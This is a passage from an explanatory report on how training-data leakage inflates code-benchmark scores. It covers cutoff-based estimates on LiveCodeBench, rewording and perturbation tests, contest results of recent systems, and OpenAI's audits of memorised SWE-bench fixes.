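The estimate is again 10 points. The control model can be better or worse than the tested model overall, because the estimate depends only on how much each model's score changes. But the method assumes that, without leakage, both scores would have changed by the same number of points. It also requires a control model that has seen none of the problems to measure the full effect of leakage.

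A control model that is too weak breaks the first of these assumptions. If it solved only 3% of the old problems and 2% of the new ones, its score would have fallen by 1 point, and the estimate would be 14 instead of 10. A score that starts at 3% can't fall much, so it would barely reflect the increase in difficulty. A control model that solves nearly all the problems could have a similar fault.

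GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have the same cutoff, so neither can serve as a control for the other. Human pass rates can serve as a very rough control. In the study by Arefin and colleagues, GPT-3.5's score fell by 40 points while the human pass rate fell by 6, so leakage would explain the remaining 34 points. In the study by Liu, Tang and colleagues, the human pass rate hardly changed, so leakage would explain nearly all of the 48-point fall. These estimates depend on the doubtful assumption that harder problems lower ChatGPT's score and the human pass rate equally. The problems could also have become harder than the human pass rate suggests, because people choose which problems to attempt and can resubmit until they pass.

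### Estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Zhang and Stadie applied these ideas to LiveCodeBench, whose creators had published every model's results for each problem. They compared a model's scores on problems from the 160 days before its cutoff with its scores on problems from the 160 days after, then subtracted the change in the average score of two control models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. By their account, both controls have cutoffs later than every problem in the benchmark, so they may have seen all the problems. But their exposure should not change suddenly at another model's cutoff.

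The estimate for GPT-4o, which has a cutoff of October 2023, was +0.090, meaning that its pass@1 fell by 9 percentage points more than the control models' did. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a cutoff of April 2024, was +0.095.

As a check, they repeated the calculation at five other dates for each model. If the method were picking up some general feature of the problems, jumps should appear at these dates too. None of the estimated jumps was statistically significant. One of them, +0.128 for Claude in December 2024, was larger than the real one, but the window ran past the end of the data and the 95% interval was −0.23 to +0.33.

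GPT-4o's result is the more reliable of the two. It was +0.094 against Gemini alone and +0.086 against DeepSeek alone. It stayed between +0.084 and +0.100 for windows of 100 to 300 days, but was significant only for windows of 160 days or more. It was +0.089 after Zhang and Stadie adjusted for difficulty labels.

The same adjustment lowered Claude's estimate to +0.079, with an interval that just includes zero. Zhang and Stadie also checked whether the control models' scores jumped at the same dates. The estimated jump was close to zero at GPT-4o's cutoff, but −0.063 at Claude's, with an interval from −0.180 to +0.040. That interval is too wide to show that the control models were stable at Claude's cutoff, which is another concern about Claude's estimate.

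GPT-4o's nine points is much less than ChatGPT's drop of 48, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. LiveCodeBench mixes LeetCode problems with AtCoder ones, on which Jain and colleagues saw no clear drop. LeetCode supplied about 46% of the problems in the 2024 edition, so if all of GPT-4o's leakage was on those, nine points overall corresponds to roughly 20 points on LeetCode. That is still less than half of ChatGPT's drop, which also includes any change in difficulty over time and covers problems from many years before the cutoff.

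Zhang and Stadie also tried their methods on forecasting questions and detected leakage that they had deliberately put into a model's training data.

### Estimates for later models

The published results did not include newer models with cutoffs in 2024, so Zhang and Stadie had four of them write one program for each problem. They used their own software to grade the programs with the benchmark's tests. When they checked the software beforehand, it agreed with 98.3% of the published verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.

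| Model | Cutoff | Estimated jump | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | May 2024 | +0.005 | −0.058 to +0.072 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | July 2024 | +0.051 | −0.013 to +0.115 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −0.119 | −0.185 to −0.051 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | December 2024 | −0.002 | −0.078 to +0.075 |

The estimated jumps for GPT-5-Mini and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are close to zero. If the method's assumptions hold, their intervals rule out a jump as large as GPT-4o's, but not one of five or six points.

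DeepSeek-V3's result is inconclusive. Its estimate at its own cutoff is positive but not significant. Its only significant estimates are at earlier dates, +0.079 in April 2024 and +0.103 in May. Zhang and Stadie do not count this as a detection. They suggest that the model's training data contained solutions from that spring's contests without a sharp end in July. One might see this pattern if the model's effective cutoff for contest solutions was a couple of months before its stated one.

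GPT-5's estimate is significantly negative. Taken literally, it would mean that having solutions in its training data lowered GPT-5's score by 12 points, which makes no sense as a measure of recall. The control models' scores improved more than GPT-5's on problems from after September 2024, so the assumption that both would have changed equally was wrong. Zhang and Stadie treat the result as a failure of this assumption but do not identify the cause. GPT-5 may have been near a ceiling, since a very strong model has less room to improve when the problems become easier.

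This failure also weakens the results for the other three models. If the control models' scores can diverge from GPT-5's by 12 points for reasons unrelated to leakage, a smaller divergence could hide a real jump in GPT-5-Mini or Kimi K2. The estimates close to zero are some, but not strong, evidence that leakage gave these models little advantage on problems from before their cutoffs.

### Why the jump is not the total effect

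Even a correct estimate of the jump measures leakage only for problems from just before the cutoff, whose solutions have had the least time to spread. A popular problem from 2016 may have thousands of copies in the training data, and the jump doesn't measure how much those copies help. Total leakage across all old problems could therefore be much larger than the jump.

Leakage also differs between problems. For code, Zhang and Stadie suppose that a model reproduces a memorised solution with probability w, and otherwise attempts the problem honestly with a success rate of p₀. Its overall success rate is then

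w + (1 − w) × p₀,

and the leakage is w × (1 − p₀). With a 30% chance of recall, a problem that the model would solve 90% of the time anyway gains only 3 points, while one that it would solve 10% of the time gains 27. The jump therefore depends on which problems happen to fall near the cutoff.

If ChatGPT's scores on newer LeetCode problems equal what it would score on older ones without recall, the formula implies that its chance of recalling a solution is 79% for easy problems, 66% for medium ones and 40% for hard ones. Recall could plausibly fall with difficulty, because hard problems tend to have longer solutions and fewer people post them. But if the newer problems are harder, these figures are upper estimates, because the calculation attributes the entire drop in scores to recall.

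Zhang and Stadie tried to estimate GPT-4o's total leakage in two ways, and neither worked. They first used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as a control, since it could not have seen any of the problems. This gave much larger estimates, between 14.5 and 16.8 points. However, GPT-4's scores did not rise and fall with GPT-4o's from quarter to quarter (the correlation was below 0.4), so they were a poor guide to how GPT-4o's scores would have changed without leakage. GPT-4 may simply have been too weak, in which case the estimates are too high.

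They then fitted a curve to GPT-4o's scores on problems from after its cutoff and extended the curve backwards to predict how the model would have scored on older problems without memorisation. The result depended almost entirely on the shape of the curve and the length of the period they used. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the estimates ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 points.

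## What happens when an old problem is reworded or changed?

Comparing old problems with new ones means comparing different problems. Researchers can avoid this by altering a single problem and testing whether the model still solves it. They can reword the problem so that the same program is still correct, or change the task with a small edit to the text so that the published solution is now wrong.

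Two Sum, which asks for two numbers that add up to a target, shows the difference between rewording a problem and changing it. *Beyond Memorization* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) rewords it to ask for the positions of two weights whose combined total matches a given value. The usual program solves both versions. It fails if the problem instead asks for two numbers whose difference is the target. For the list 4, 9, 2, 6 and the target 7, the answer is positions 1 and 2 (counting from 0), because 9 − 2 = 7, but the usual program looks for two numbers that add up to 7 and finds none. A lookup table still works, but the program has to search it for a number that differs from the current one by the target.

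How a model copes with each version should depend on how it solved the original.

| How the model solved the original | Reworded problem | Changed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It reproduced a stored program | Succeeds only if it still recognises the problem | Fails, probably by giving the old program |
| It remembered which method works and wrote the program itself | Succeeds if it still recognises the problem | Succeeds if the old method still fits |
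| It worked out a solution from what it had learned on other problems | Succeeds about as often as before | Succeeds about as often as before, if the new problem is equally hard |

Rewording a problem can't show whether a model remembered a program or a method, because it affects both in the same way. Changing the requirement can help distinguish them, for example by replacing the sum in Two Sum with a difference. But a model that solves this version may still have remembered the lookup table method, or may have seen this version too, since it is also a common exercise.

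### Rewording 400 LiveCodeBench problems

In a 2026 revision of their paper, retitled *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues reworded the 400 problems in the first release of LiveCodeBench, which date from May 2023 to March 2024. They had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite each problem with new names, a new setting and new test values, keeping the algorithm and the difficulty the same. For example, the strings "abc" and "acb" might become "XYZ" and "XZY". They then tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and report that the post-cutoff drop was no longer clear.

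GPT-4o's result is more useful than GPT-4's. All 400 problems are newer than the training cutoffs of both the original GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Unless the researchers used a later version of GPT-4, the set had no problems from before its cutoff, so its score could not drop between older and newer problems on either side of that date.

If the drop in scores from older to newer problems disappears after rewording, the interpretation depends on which scores changed. Suppose a model solves 60% of the older problems and 40% of the newer ones in their original wording.

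- If the whole gap comes from solutions that the model recalls when it recognises the text, rewording should lower the older score to 40% and leave the newer one alone.
- If the newer problems are simply harder, rewording should leave both scores where they were, and the drop should remain.
- If the newer score rises to 60%, recall is not the explanation. The original wording of the newer problems may have confused the model, or the rewording may have helped it.

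The drop disappears in the first and last cases. Zhang, Dev and colleagues show the scores only in a chart, and they don't discuss whether scores fell on the older problems or rose on the newer ones.

Both possibilities are plausible. When Huang and colleagues simplified the descriptions of new Codeforces problems, GPT-4 did not consistently do better, so clearer wording alone seems unlikely to raise the newer scores by much. On the other hand, o4-mini's training cutoff of June 2024 is later than every problem in the set, so it may have known the published solutions, and its rewordings could contain hints about them. These would help GPT-4o most on problems whose solutions it had not seen.

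The test also has only about 36 problems a month (400 over eleven months), so a monthly score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points. Zhang and Stadie estimated a 9-point jump for GPT-4o at its cutoff, which would be hard to see in monthly scores with or without rewording. Faulty rewordings could also shrink the drop. If a fifth of the new versions had a wrong expected output, scores of 60% and 40% would become 48% and 32%, reducing the drop from 20 points to 16.

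It is also hard to judge how well the rewording disguised the problems. Zhang, Dev and colleagues say they deliberately kept the changes light. Their examples are Two Sum, the median of two sorted lists and the longest valid run of brackets. These are among the oldest problems on LeetCode, so they can't be typical of a set that starts in May 2023. A programmer would recognise the reworded Two Sum at once, and a model that has seen thousands of copies of the original might too.

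If GPT-4o's scores on older problems did fall after rewording, its recall depended heavily on wording, and the original drop on newer problems was not mainly due to their being harder. The Hubble experiments make such narrow recall plausible, since models trained on data with test questions inserted sometimes did no better on those questions when the format changed.

### Rewording questions about papers and news

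The LiveCodeBench test was a check on a larger experiment with scientific papers. Zhang, Dev and colleagues generated 1,643 questions from 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. They used language models to pick out theorems with a single definite answer and turn each into a question. For example, one theorem gives a formula for how far along a sequence one must look to find a stretch where its terms stay close together, and that formula is the answer to the question.

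The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and found no consistent drop in scores after the cutoffs. In mathematics, the change ranged from a fall of 5.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B to a rise of 4.1 points for Llama 4 Scout, and six of the eight models did better on the later papers. When the researchers made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers, the same models scored lower on questions from after the cutoffs.

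The 2025 version of the paper suggested that its questions resisted contamination because answering them took several steps of reasoning. The LiveCodeBench result undermines that explanation, because light rewording adds no reasoning steps. The revised version argues instead that a post-cutoff drop in performance is an unreliable sign of contamination, because it can appear or disappear depending on how researchers write the questions.

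However, the two sets of arXiv questions differ in more than wording. A fill-in question tests whether the model remembers a sentence from the abstract, while a generated question requires a mathematical result that a capable model might derive, so it makes sense that exposure to the paper helps more with the first task. Zhang, Dev and colleagues also suggest that the later papers may include more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier and could hide a drop in performance.

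Their test with news is closer to pure rewording. They built multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's record of current events and had o4-mini rewrite each question without changing the options or the answer. The next table gives the score on events after the cutoff minus the score on events before it.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 points | −0.62 points |
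| GPT-4 | −1.04 points | +2.81 points |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 points | −4.99 points |

All three figures moved in the same direction, by two to four points. But about two thirds of GPT-4o mini's drop remained, so rewording did not reliably remove the drop. GPT-4's result on the reworded questions must reflect chance, hints in the rewording, or questions that happened to be easier. It can't reflect better knowledge of the later events, because they happened after GPT-4's training data ended.

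### Tracing answers back to training documents

Zhang, Dev and colleagues also used influence functions to look for a mechanism. These estimate how much a model's answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. Roughly, they compare the adjustment that the document makes to the model's internal numbers with the adjustment that would make the answer more probable. The more closely the two match, the higher the document's influence.

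The method needs access to the training data, so the researchers used OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion parameters. They took 40 arXiv papers that were certainly in its training data, made a fill-in question and a generated question for each, and ranked 10,000 training documents by their influence on the answers.

| | Fill-in questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Source paper ranked first | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
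| Source paper in the top three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |

The difference is too large to be chance, even with only 40 papers. It fits the idea that a fill-in question draws on the model's memory of one document and a generated question draws on many. But a fill-in question also repeats much of the abstract's text, which could raise the paper's rank whether or not the model remembers the missing part. The source paper still had some influence on the generated questions, since it ranked first for seven of the 40, and luck would put it first only about once in 10,000. The experiment included no code, and a coding problem differs from a fill-in question because the model receives the text of the problem but may remember the text of the solution.

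The researchers stress that contamination can be present even when scores don't drop. All 40 papers were in OLMo 2's training data, yet questions written in the generated style show no consistent drop in the eight models tested. Steady scores on a reworded version of a contaminated benchmark therefore don't prove that the contamination no longer matters.

### Damaging the text

Another technique corrupts the prompt without changing the task. The idea is that a model reciting a stored text needs the right cue, so slight damage makes its answer suddenly much worse, while a model that understands the text gets worse gradually. Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Interpolation?*, flipped random bits in the text's binary encoding, which turns some characters into others. They increased the damage in steps from 0% to 5% and counted the text as memorised if the largest drop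 in answer quality between one step and the next exceeded a chosen threshold.

GPT-4o completed 100 programs from HumanEval, and the method flagged 60 of them as memorised at the lowest threshold, 30 at the middle one and 23 at the highest. For 100 articles from *The New York Times*, the counts were 5, 1 and 0. HumanEval's count was much higher at every threshold, which fits the other evidence that it has leaked into training data, but the number of problems counted as memorised ranges from 23 to 60 depending on the threshold.

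The method seems to raise few false alarms but miss many passages the model was trained on. On Pythia, an open model, it flagged about 2% of passages the model had never seen and a little over 20% of passages the researchers had deliberately trained the model on ten times.

They set the thresholds for GPT-4o using LBPP, the harder replacement for HumanEval. GPT-4o's answers were probably worse on LBPP than on HumanEval even before any damage, so they had less room to get worse. The thresholds may therefore be too low for an easy set like HumanEval.

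In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) applied the method to eight open code models and 19 sets of coding tasks. StarCoder was highly sensitive to damage (scoring up to 0.8) on APPS, a set its developers had included in its training data. By contrast, scores were only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that many researchers suspect has leaked, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other bug-fixing sets. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that models generalise from Defects4J. But a high score alone doesn't show that a model memorised the original because, as they acknowledge, the model may instead know too little about the subject to cope with a damaged version.

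### Changing the rules of the language

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test that changed the programming language instead of the problems. The researchers invented ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 to write and evaluate ThonPy programs for HumanEval problems. A memorised Python solution will often fail in ThonPy, because any line that refers to item 0 is wrong and many others are off by one.

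A model could also fail because it had missed the instruction. To check, the researchers gave the models very simple programs whose output differs between the two languages, such as one that picks a single item from a list. They chose to number list items from 1 because real languages such as MATLAB and R do so, which meant the idea was not new to the models.

ThonPy was one of eleven tasks, along with addition in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. On most of them, the models did better than chance under the altered rules, but they consistently did worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions.

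For coding, this is better evidence that models are used to Python than that they have memorised solutions. ThonPy changes every problem in the same way, so a model used to Python would make the same mistakes on a newly published problem. A person who has only used Python would also make some of them.

### Changing one step of the solution

A more direct test is to change each problem separately. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to alter one core step in a problem's reference solution and then write a matching description that stayed close to the original text. For example, one problem was to write a number in binary, so 8 becomes "1000". In the changed version, the binary digits had to be in reverse order, so 8 becomes "0001". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original but failed the changed version.

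They did this for the 378 short problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter tests, and for the 1,140 problems of BigCodeBench, which require more complicated calls to software libraries. They also had GPT-5 make a control version of every problem by rewording the text without changing the task, solution or tests. The next table averages the results for six sizes of Qwen2.5. It leaves out the BigCodeBench result for the smallest model, which solved fewer than 10% of the original problems there.

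| Test set | Original | Reworded | Changed requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 62.4% | 63.4% | 56.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 35.0% | 33.1% | 19.5% |

Rewording made almost no difference, while changing the requirement lowered scores by 6 points on MBPP+ and nearly 16 on BigCodeBench. This seems to conflict with the idea that light rewording removes the advantage of having seen a problem. Much of MBPP is in public training data, so if Qwen2.5 was recalling solutions from the problems' wording, its MBPP+ score should have fallen when that wording changed. Either it was not relying much on recall, or it could still recall the solutions when the problems were reworded. The second is quite likely for problems this short.

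The results suggest that much of the drop in scores on changed problems has a cause other than recall, even though the failures look like recall at first. The models had far more chance to memorise MBPP, which dates from 2021, than BigCodeBench, which dates from 2024, yet they lost far less on MBPP. Larger models also coped better with the changes, although they generally memorise more. On MBPP+, the smallest Qwen2.5 model's score fell from 40% to 29%, while the largest model's rose from 75% to 77%.

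The third comes from an experiment in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on four fifths of the BigCodeBench problems and their solutions, then tested it on the rest. Its score on the original test problems rose from 25.9% to 27.6%. On the changed versions, it lost 44% of its original score, up from 37% before the extra training. Its programs for these versions also became about twice as similar to the original solutions, even though the extra training had not included those solutions. The model had apparently learned a general tendency to write the usual program for a given kind of task, which made it worse at responding to changes in a problem.

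To summarise such results, the researchers multiply two numbers:

index = similarity × (1 − score on changed problems / score on original problems).

Similarity is how closely the model's programs for the changed problems resemble the original solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest Qwen2.5 lost 39% of its BigCodeBench score and had a similarity of about 0.30, which gives an index of 0.11. But a correct program for a changed problem also resembles the original solution, because only one step is different. Reversing the binary digits, for example, takes a few extra characters of Python. A high index can therefore come from either a model repeating the old program or a model interpreting the change correctly but making a mistake in implementing it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that the index does not show whether a problem was in the training data.

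### Are the changed problems harder or less clear?

Changed problems may simply be worse than the originals. To test this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had four experienced programmers compare each pair without seeing the models' results.

| Programmers' verdict on the changed problem | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 5% | 10% |
| About as hard | 91% | 79% |
| Harder | 4% | 11% |
| How well the text matches the solution (out of 5) | 4.95 | 4.81 |

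Greater difficulty, as judged by people, can't explain most of the drop on BigCodeBench. Even if the models had solved the 11% of problems in the "harder" row at the average rate before the change and failed all of them afterwards, the score would have fallen by only about 4 of the 16 points, and the easier problems would have offset some of that.

The tests are a more serious concern. For MBPP+, the researchers kept the official test inputs and recalculated the correct outputs. For BigCodeBench, they had to write new tests for every changed problem. If the new tests were stricter than the old ones, or checked details that the description left out, correct programs would fail. The reworded control wouldn't expose this problem, because it uses the original tests. This may partly explain why the drop is so much larger on BigCodeBench, and it makes the 6-point drop on MBPP+ the safer estimate.

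A change can also be harder for a model than for a person for reasons unrelated to having seen the solution. "Convert to binary" is a far more common request than "convert to binary in reverse order", and a model trained to predict likely text will tend towards the common one even if it has never seen this particular problem. *RepoReasoner* (2026) tested how well models could reason about rewritten code from software repositories, and every model did worse than on the original code. In one case, the models understood a function that checks the properties of a dictionary, but struggled to spot the invalid properties in the rewritten version. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but a model that had never seen the repository might also expect code to follow the usual pattern.

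A better experiment would make the same changes to problems from before and after a model's cutoff. Unfamiliar requests and stricter tests should lower both scores by similar amounts, but if the model is recalling particular solutions, its score should fall more on the older problems. Neither MBPP+ nor BigCodeBench allows this comparison, because each was released all at once, but a collection of dated contest problems such as LiveCodeBench would.

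## Do the models of 2025 and 2026 still do worse on new problems?

In 2023, researchers found that models scored high on old problems and low on new ones. Low scores on new problems are no longer typical. GPT-4 solved no new Codeforces problems above the easiest band, but the best systems of 2025 and 2026 have beaten nearly all human contestants on previously unpublished problems. There is much less evidence on whether these systems would do better still on comparable old problems.

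### Contests held after training

Live contests are the clearest test of how well models solve unfamiliar problems. The organisers keep the problems secret until the contest begins, so a model's training data can't contain the solutions, whatever its stated cutoff.

The main results come from two student competitions, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), and from the contest site AtCoder. The last column shows where each system's result would have ranked among the human contestants or teams.

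| Contest | System | Result | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | Gold-medal level | 6th |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 1st |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | 2nd |
| AtCoder contest 2026 | OpenAI | Ahead of every human contestant | 1st |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 of 600 points | 1st |

Only five of the 330 school students who competed individually at the 2025 IOI finished ahead of OpenAI's system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. The system had the same five-hour limit as the students and could submit at most 50 programs per problem. OpenAI used several general-purpose models together and, unlike in previous years, did not train one specifically for the event.

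At the ICPC finals, university teams of three have five hours to solve the problems, and a program must pass every hidden test to count. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system received the problems in the same PDF as the students and sent its programs to an official judge. GPT-5 solved eleven of the problems and an experimental model solved the last. According to OpenAI's statement, which Willison quotes, the system's first submission was correct on eleven problems and its ninth was correct on the hardest. An OpenAI researcher later confirmed that the system could run code but had no internet access.

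Google's system started ten minutes after the students. It solved ten problems in a combined 677 minutes, and Google DeepMind (2025) calculates that this would have put it second.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system beat every human contestant in a 2026 AtCoder contest. OpenAI says it did not train its systems specifically for any of these competitions.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such a system works. NVIDIA ran its system during the IOI in August 2026, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 points, while the gold-medal threshold was 361.12 and the best student, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 (also reported in Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026). The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise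 it.

For each problem, the system worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, the model wrote up to 200 programs, and the system picked ten that differed from one another and submitted them. IOI problems have subtasks, such as a version with small inputs, that earn part of the marks. The system gave the model the judge's scores for these subtasks, along with some of the earlier programs, to guide its next attempts. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and the system ran them on its own test inputs to choose the final ten.

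NVIDIA's system made 50 submissions, the limit for a student, but chose them from up to 1,800 programs per problem, using up to 760 high-end processors. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the system and the students did not have equal resources.

The extra attempts make a large difference to the score. With one program per problem, the version of the model that NVIDIA used in the live run scored 52.8% on the 2025 olympiad, or about 317 points, when gold required 438.3. OpenAI's eleven correct first submissions may also have come after many attempts, since a system that can run code can write and discard programs before it submits one.

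These scores therefore aren't comparable with ChatGPT's 20% on newer LeetCode problems, where it wrote one program per prompt and couldn't test it. But more attempts alone can't explain the improvement. When Huang and colleagues let GPT-4 write several programs for each Codeforces problem, it still scored lower on problems published after its training cutoff, many of which were far easier than olympiad problems.

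### Recent problems are not always new to the model

Benchmarks also show a large improvement. LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder test modelled on LiveCodeBench, became known in 2025 because models scored at or near zero on its hard problems. Some small open models still did in March 2026. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model scored 0.7% on hard problems from the first quarter of 2025 and zero on those from the second.

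Larger models have since done much better on the whole benchmark. When Ficek and colleagues tested several open models with one program per problem, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 solved 83.8%, compared with 45.6% for the NVIDIA model from March. The overall figure doesn't show how many of the hard problems GLM-5.2 solved.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports results for 53 Codeforces problems from contests held between September 2024 and February 2025. The problems come from Division 2, which is for contestants below the site's top levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 83.5% of them in C++, averaged over eight attempts at each. The researchers wrote their own test cases, so some programs that passed might fail on the real site, but the result is still far above GPT-4's.

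The highest scores are on olympiad problems. On Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard updated on 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra score 100% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores about 95%. The two perfect scores cost $5.31 and $6.50 per test, so they required far less computing power than NVIDIA's 760 processors.

None of these three results clearly comes from problems published after the model's training cutoff. Google released Gemini 3.0 Pro in late 2025, months after the last contest in the Codeforces set, so the model's training data may include published solutions. GLM-5.2's training data may likewise include solutions to LiveCodeBench Pro problems from early 2025. By November 2026, the solutions to every olympiad were public too. These scores show how well the models now do on difficult problems, but only the live contests show how well they do on difficult problems they can't have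 seen.

### Is there still an advantage on old problems?

A model can score well on new problems and still score higher on old ones. The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and Stadie's analysis of LiveCodeBench, where the estimated jumps at the cutoff were near zero for GPT-5-Mini and Kimi K2. Their method failed for GPT-5, and they see this as a general risk when comparing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

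*Nemotron-Cascade 2* also has scores for four NVIDIA models on LiveCodeBench Pro problems from two successive quarters of 2025.

| Model | Easy, first → second quarter | Medium, first → second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (30B) | 88.1% → 87.0% | 39.2% → 27.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | 83.0% → 81.7% | 31.0% → 23.2% |
| Nemotron-Cascade (14B) | 71.6% → 68.9% | 16.3% → 10.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | 60.3% → 54.5% | 6.0% → 3.5% |

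All four models did worse on the later problems, and on the medium ones they lost between a quarter and two fifths of their score. This fall is smaller than the 2023 drop, and nothing ties it to a training cutoff. The simplest explanation is that the later medium problems were harder. The models come from one company and may share much of their training data, so they can't serve as controls for one another. A model from another developer, with a clearly different cutoff, would be more informative.

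The two olympiads allow another rough comparison. Ficek and colleagues used the standard version of NVIDIA's method, with 200 programs in every round, and averaged 502.0 points on the 2025 problems and 521.7 on the 2026 ones. Students apparently found the 2026 problems harder, since the score needed for a gold medal, which roughly the top twelfth of contestants reach, fell by 77 points.

The system scored higher on the 2026 olympiad than on the 2025 one. If memory of the 2025 solutions had helped it much, one would expect the opposite, particularly since the researchers used the 2025 olympiad to choose between designs. They had removed its problems from their own additional training, but the original model could have been trained on them earlier. The comparison is weak because each olympiad has only six problems and the researchers retrained the model in between with better examples, which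 may explain the higher score.

Contest problems may be too easy to show whether memorisation helps the very best models. If GPT-6 Astra can solve nearly every olympiad problem without relying on memory, remembering solutions could barely raise its score. It would do about equally well on old and new olympiads however many solutions it had memorised, and researchers would need harder problems to detect any difference.

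### Fixing bugs in public software

Contest problems are short and self-contained, while much programming work is changing a large existing program. The best-known test of this is SWE-bench, which dates from 2023 and draws on twelve public Python projects. The model receives a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers.

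Every task in SWE-bench Verified is older than the models of 2025 and 2026, so the set can't be used to compare how they do on problems from before and after their cutoffs. Evidence of recall has to come from the models' output. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives such evidence and explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the set.

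OpenAI first audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Many of the tests checked for details that the task description did not mention. In one case, the tests called a function named get_annotation, but a programmer working from the description would have no reason to choose that name.

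These faulty tasks help detect memorisation, because a model can pass one only by guessing the missing detail or having already learned it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called edit_only. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 identified edit_only as a parameter added around Django 4.1 and inferred that the hidden tests would probably check for it.

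If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks from memory, this added about six percentage points to its score (31 of 500), about as much as the best published score rose in the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 may have been good guesses, but memory could also have helped with tasks whose tests were fair, and OpenAI doesn't estimate that effect.

To look for recall more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 knew the official fix and had up to fifteen turns per task to draw it out, while another model checked that it had not given too much away. All three models reproduced details that they could not have worked out from the prompts:

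- GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a Django login function after seeing a short piece of the task description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment there word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifying number, reproduced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

This is strong evidence that the models had memorised some of the material. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks gave such results, and the models could have memorised the material without seeing SWE-bench itself. Once a project accepts a fix, the corrected code becomes part of every later version, and the release notes describe it. An AI developer could therefore remove every copy of the benchmark from the training data and still train the model on the answers.

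OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks. Using its questioning method, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

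That score is too high for a model that solves only the tasks it can solve from their descriptions. OpenAI's automated review marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken. The tests were too lenient in 4.1% of all tasks, and in about 23% the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. A model that failed all of those 23% would score at most about 77%, so the best model must have passed at least 25 or so of them. It could have done so by recalling the original change or by guessing well from the surrounding code, and the score alone doesn't show which.

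Other benchmarks, such as SWE-rebench, keep collecting new tasks from GitHub, so researchers can compare a model's scores on bugs that programmers fixed before and after its cutoff, as LiveCodeBench does for contest problems. But if the share of broken tests, like those OpenAI found, changed from one month's tasks to the next, scores would change too, and researchers could mistake this for an effect of the cutoff.

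### Inventing a method or remembering it

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, gave the same problem to models with different training cutoffs. AI agents had to invent a better way to train a language model. The study compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published and in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

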